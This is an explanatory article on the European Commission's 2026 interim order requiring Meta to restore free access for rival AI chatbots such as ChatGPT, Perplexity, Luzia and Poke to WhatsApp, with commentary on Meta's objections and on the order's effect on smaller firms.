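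Until January 2026, people could use outside assistants inside WhatsApp, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke, according to the EU competition commissioner's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). These assistants ran through the software connection that businesses use to reach customers. In October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had announced a policy that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from this connection. Meta AI became the only general-purpose assistant on the service, though other businesses, such as online travel agents, could still use the connection.

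The policy allowed specialised services and excluded general ones, apart from Meta's own. This left users with less choice, though a critic of chatbots might welcome the preference for specialised services. A rule that favours narrow tools can protect a dominant company that exempts its own general product.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which Ribera called "not economically sustainable for competitors". Meta then offered a month of free access in May (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before the ban. It said that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position and that the damage to competition might be irreversible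 by the time of a final decision (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta faces fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The Commission rarely acts before finishing an investigation; it had last done so in 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large firms would get free use of a product that many European companies pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The point about who benefits is fair, since OpenAI hardly needs a subsidy. But Luzia and Poke gain access on the same terms, and smaller companies like these would have the most trouble reaching WhatsApp's users another way.

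The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The order doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law. It applies until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and the investigation has no deadline.
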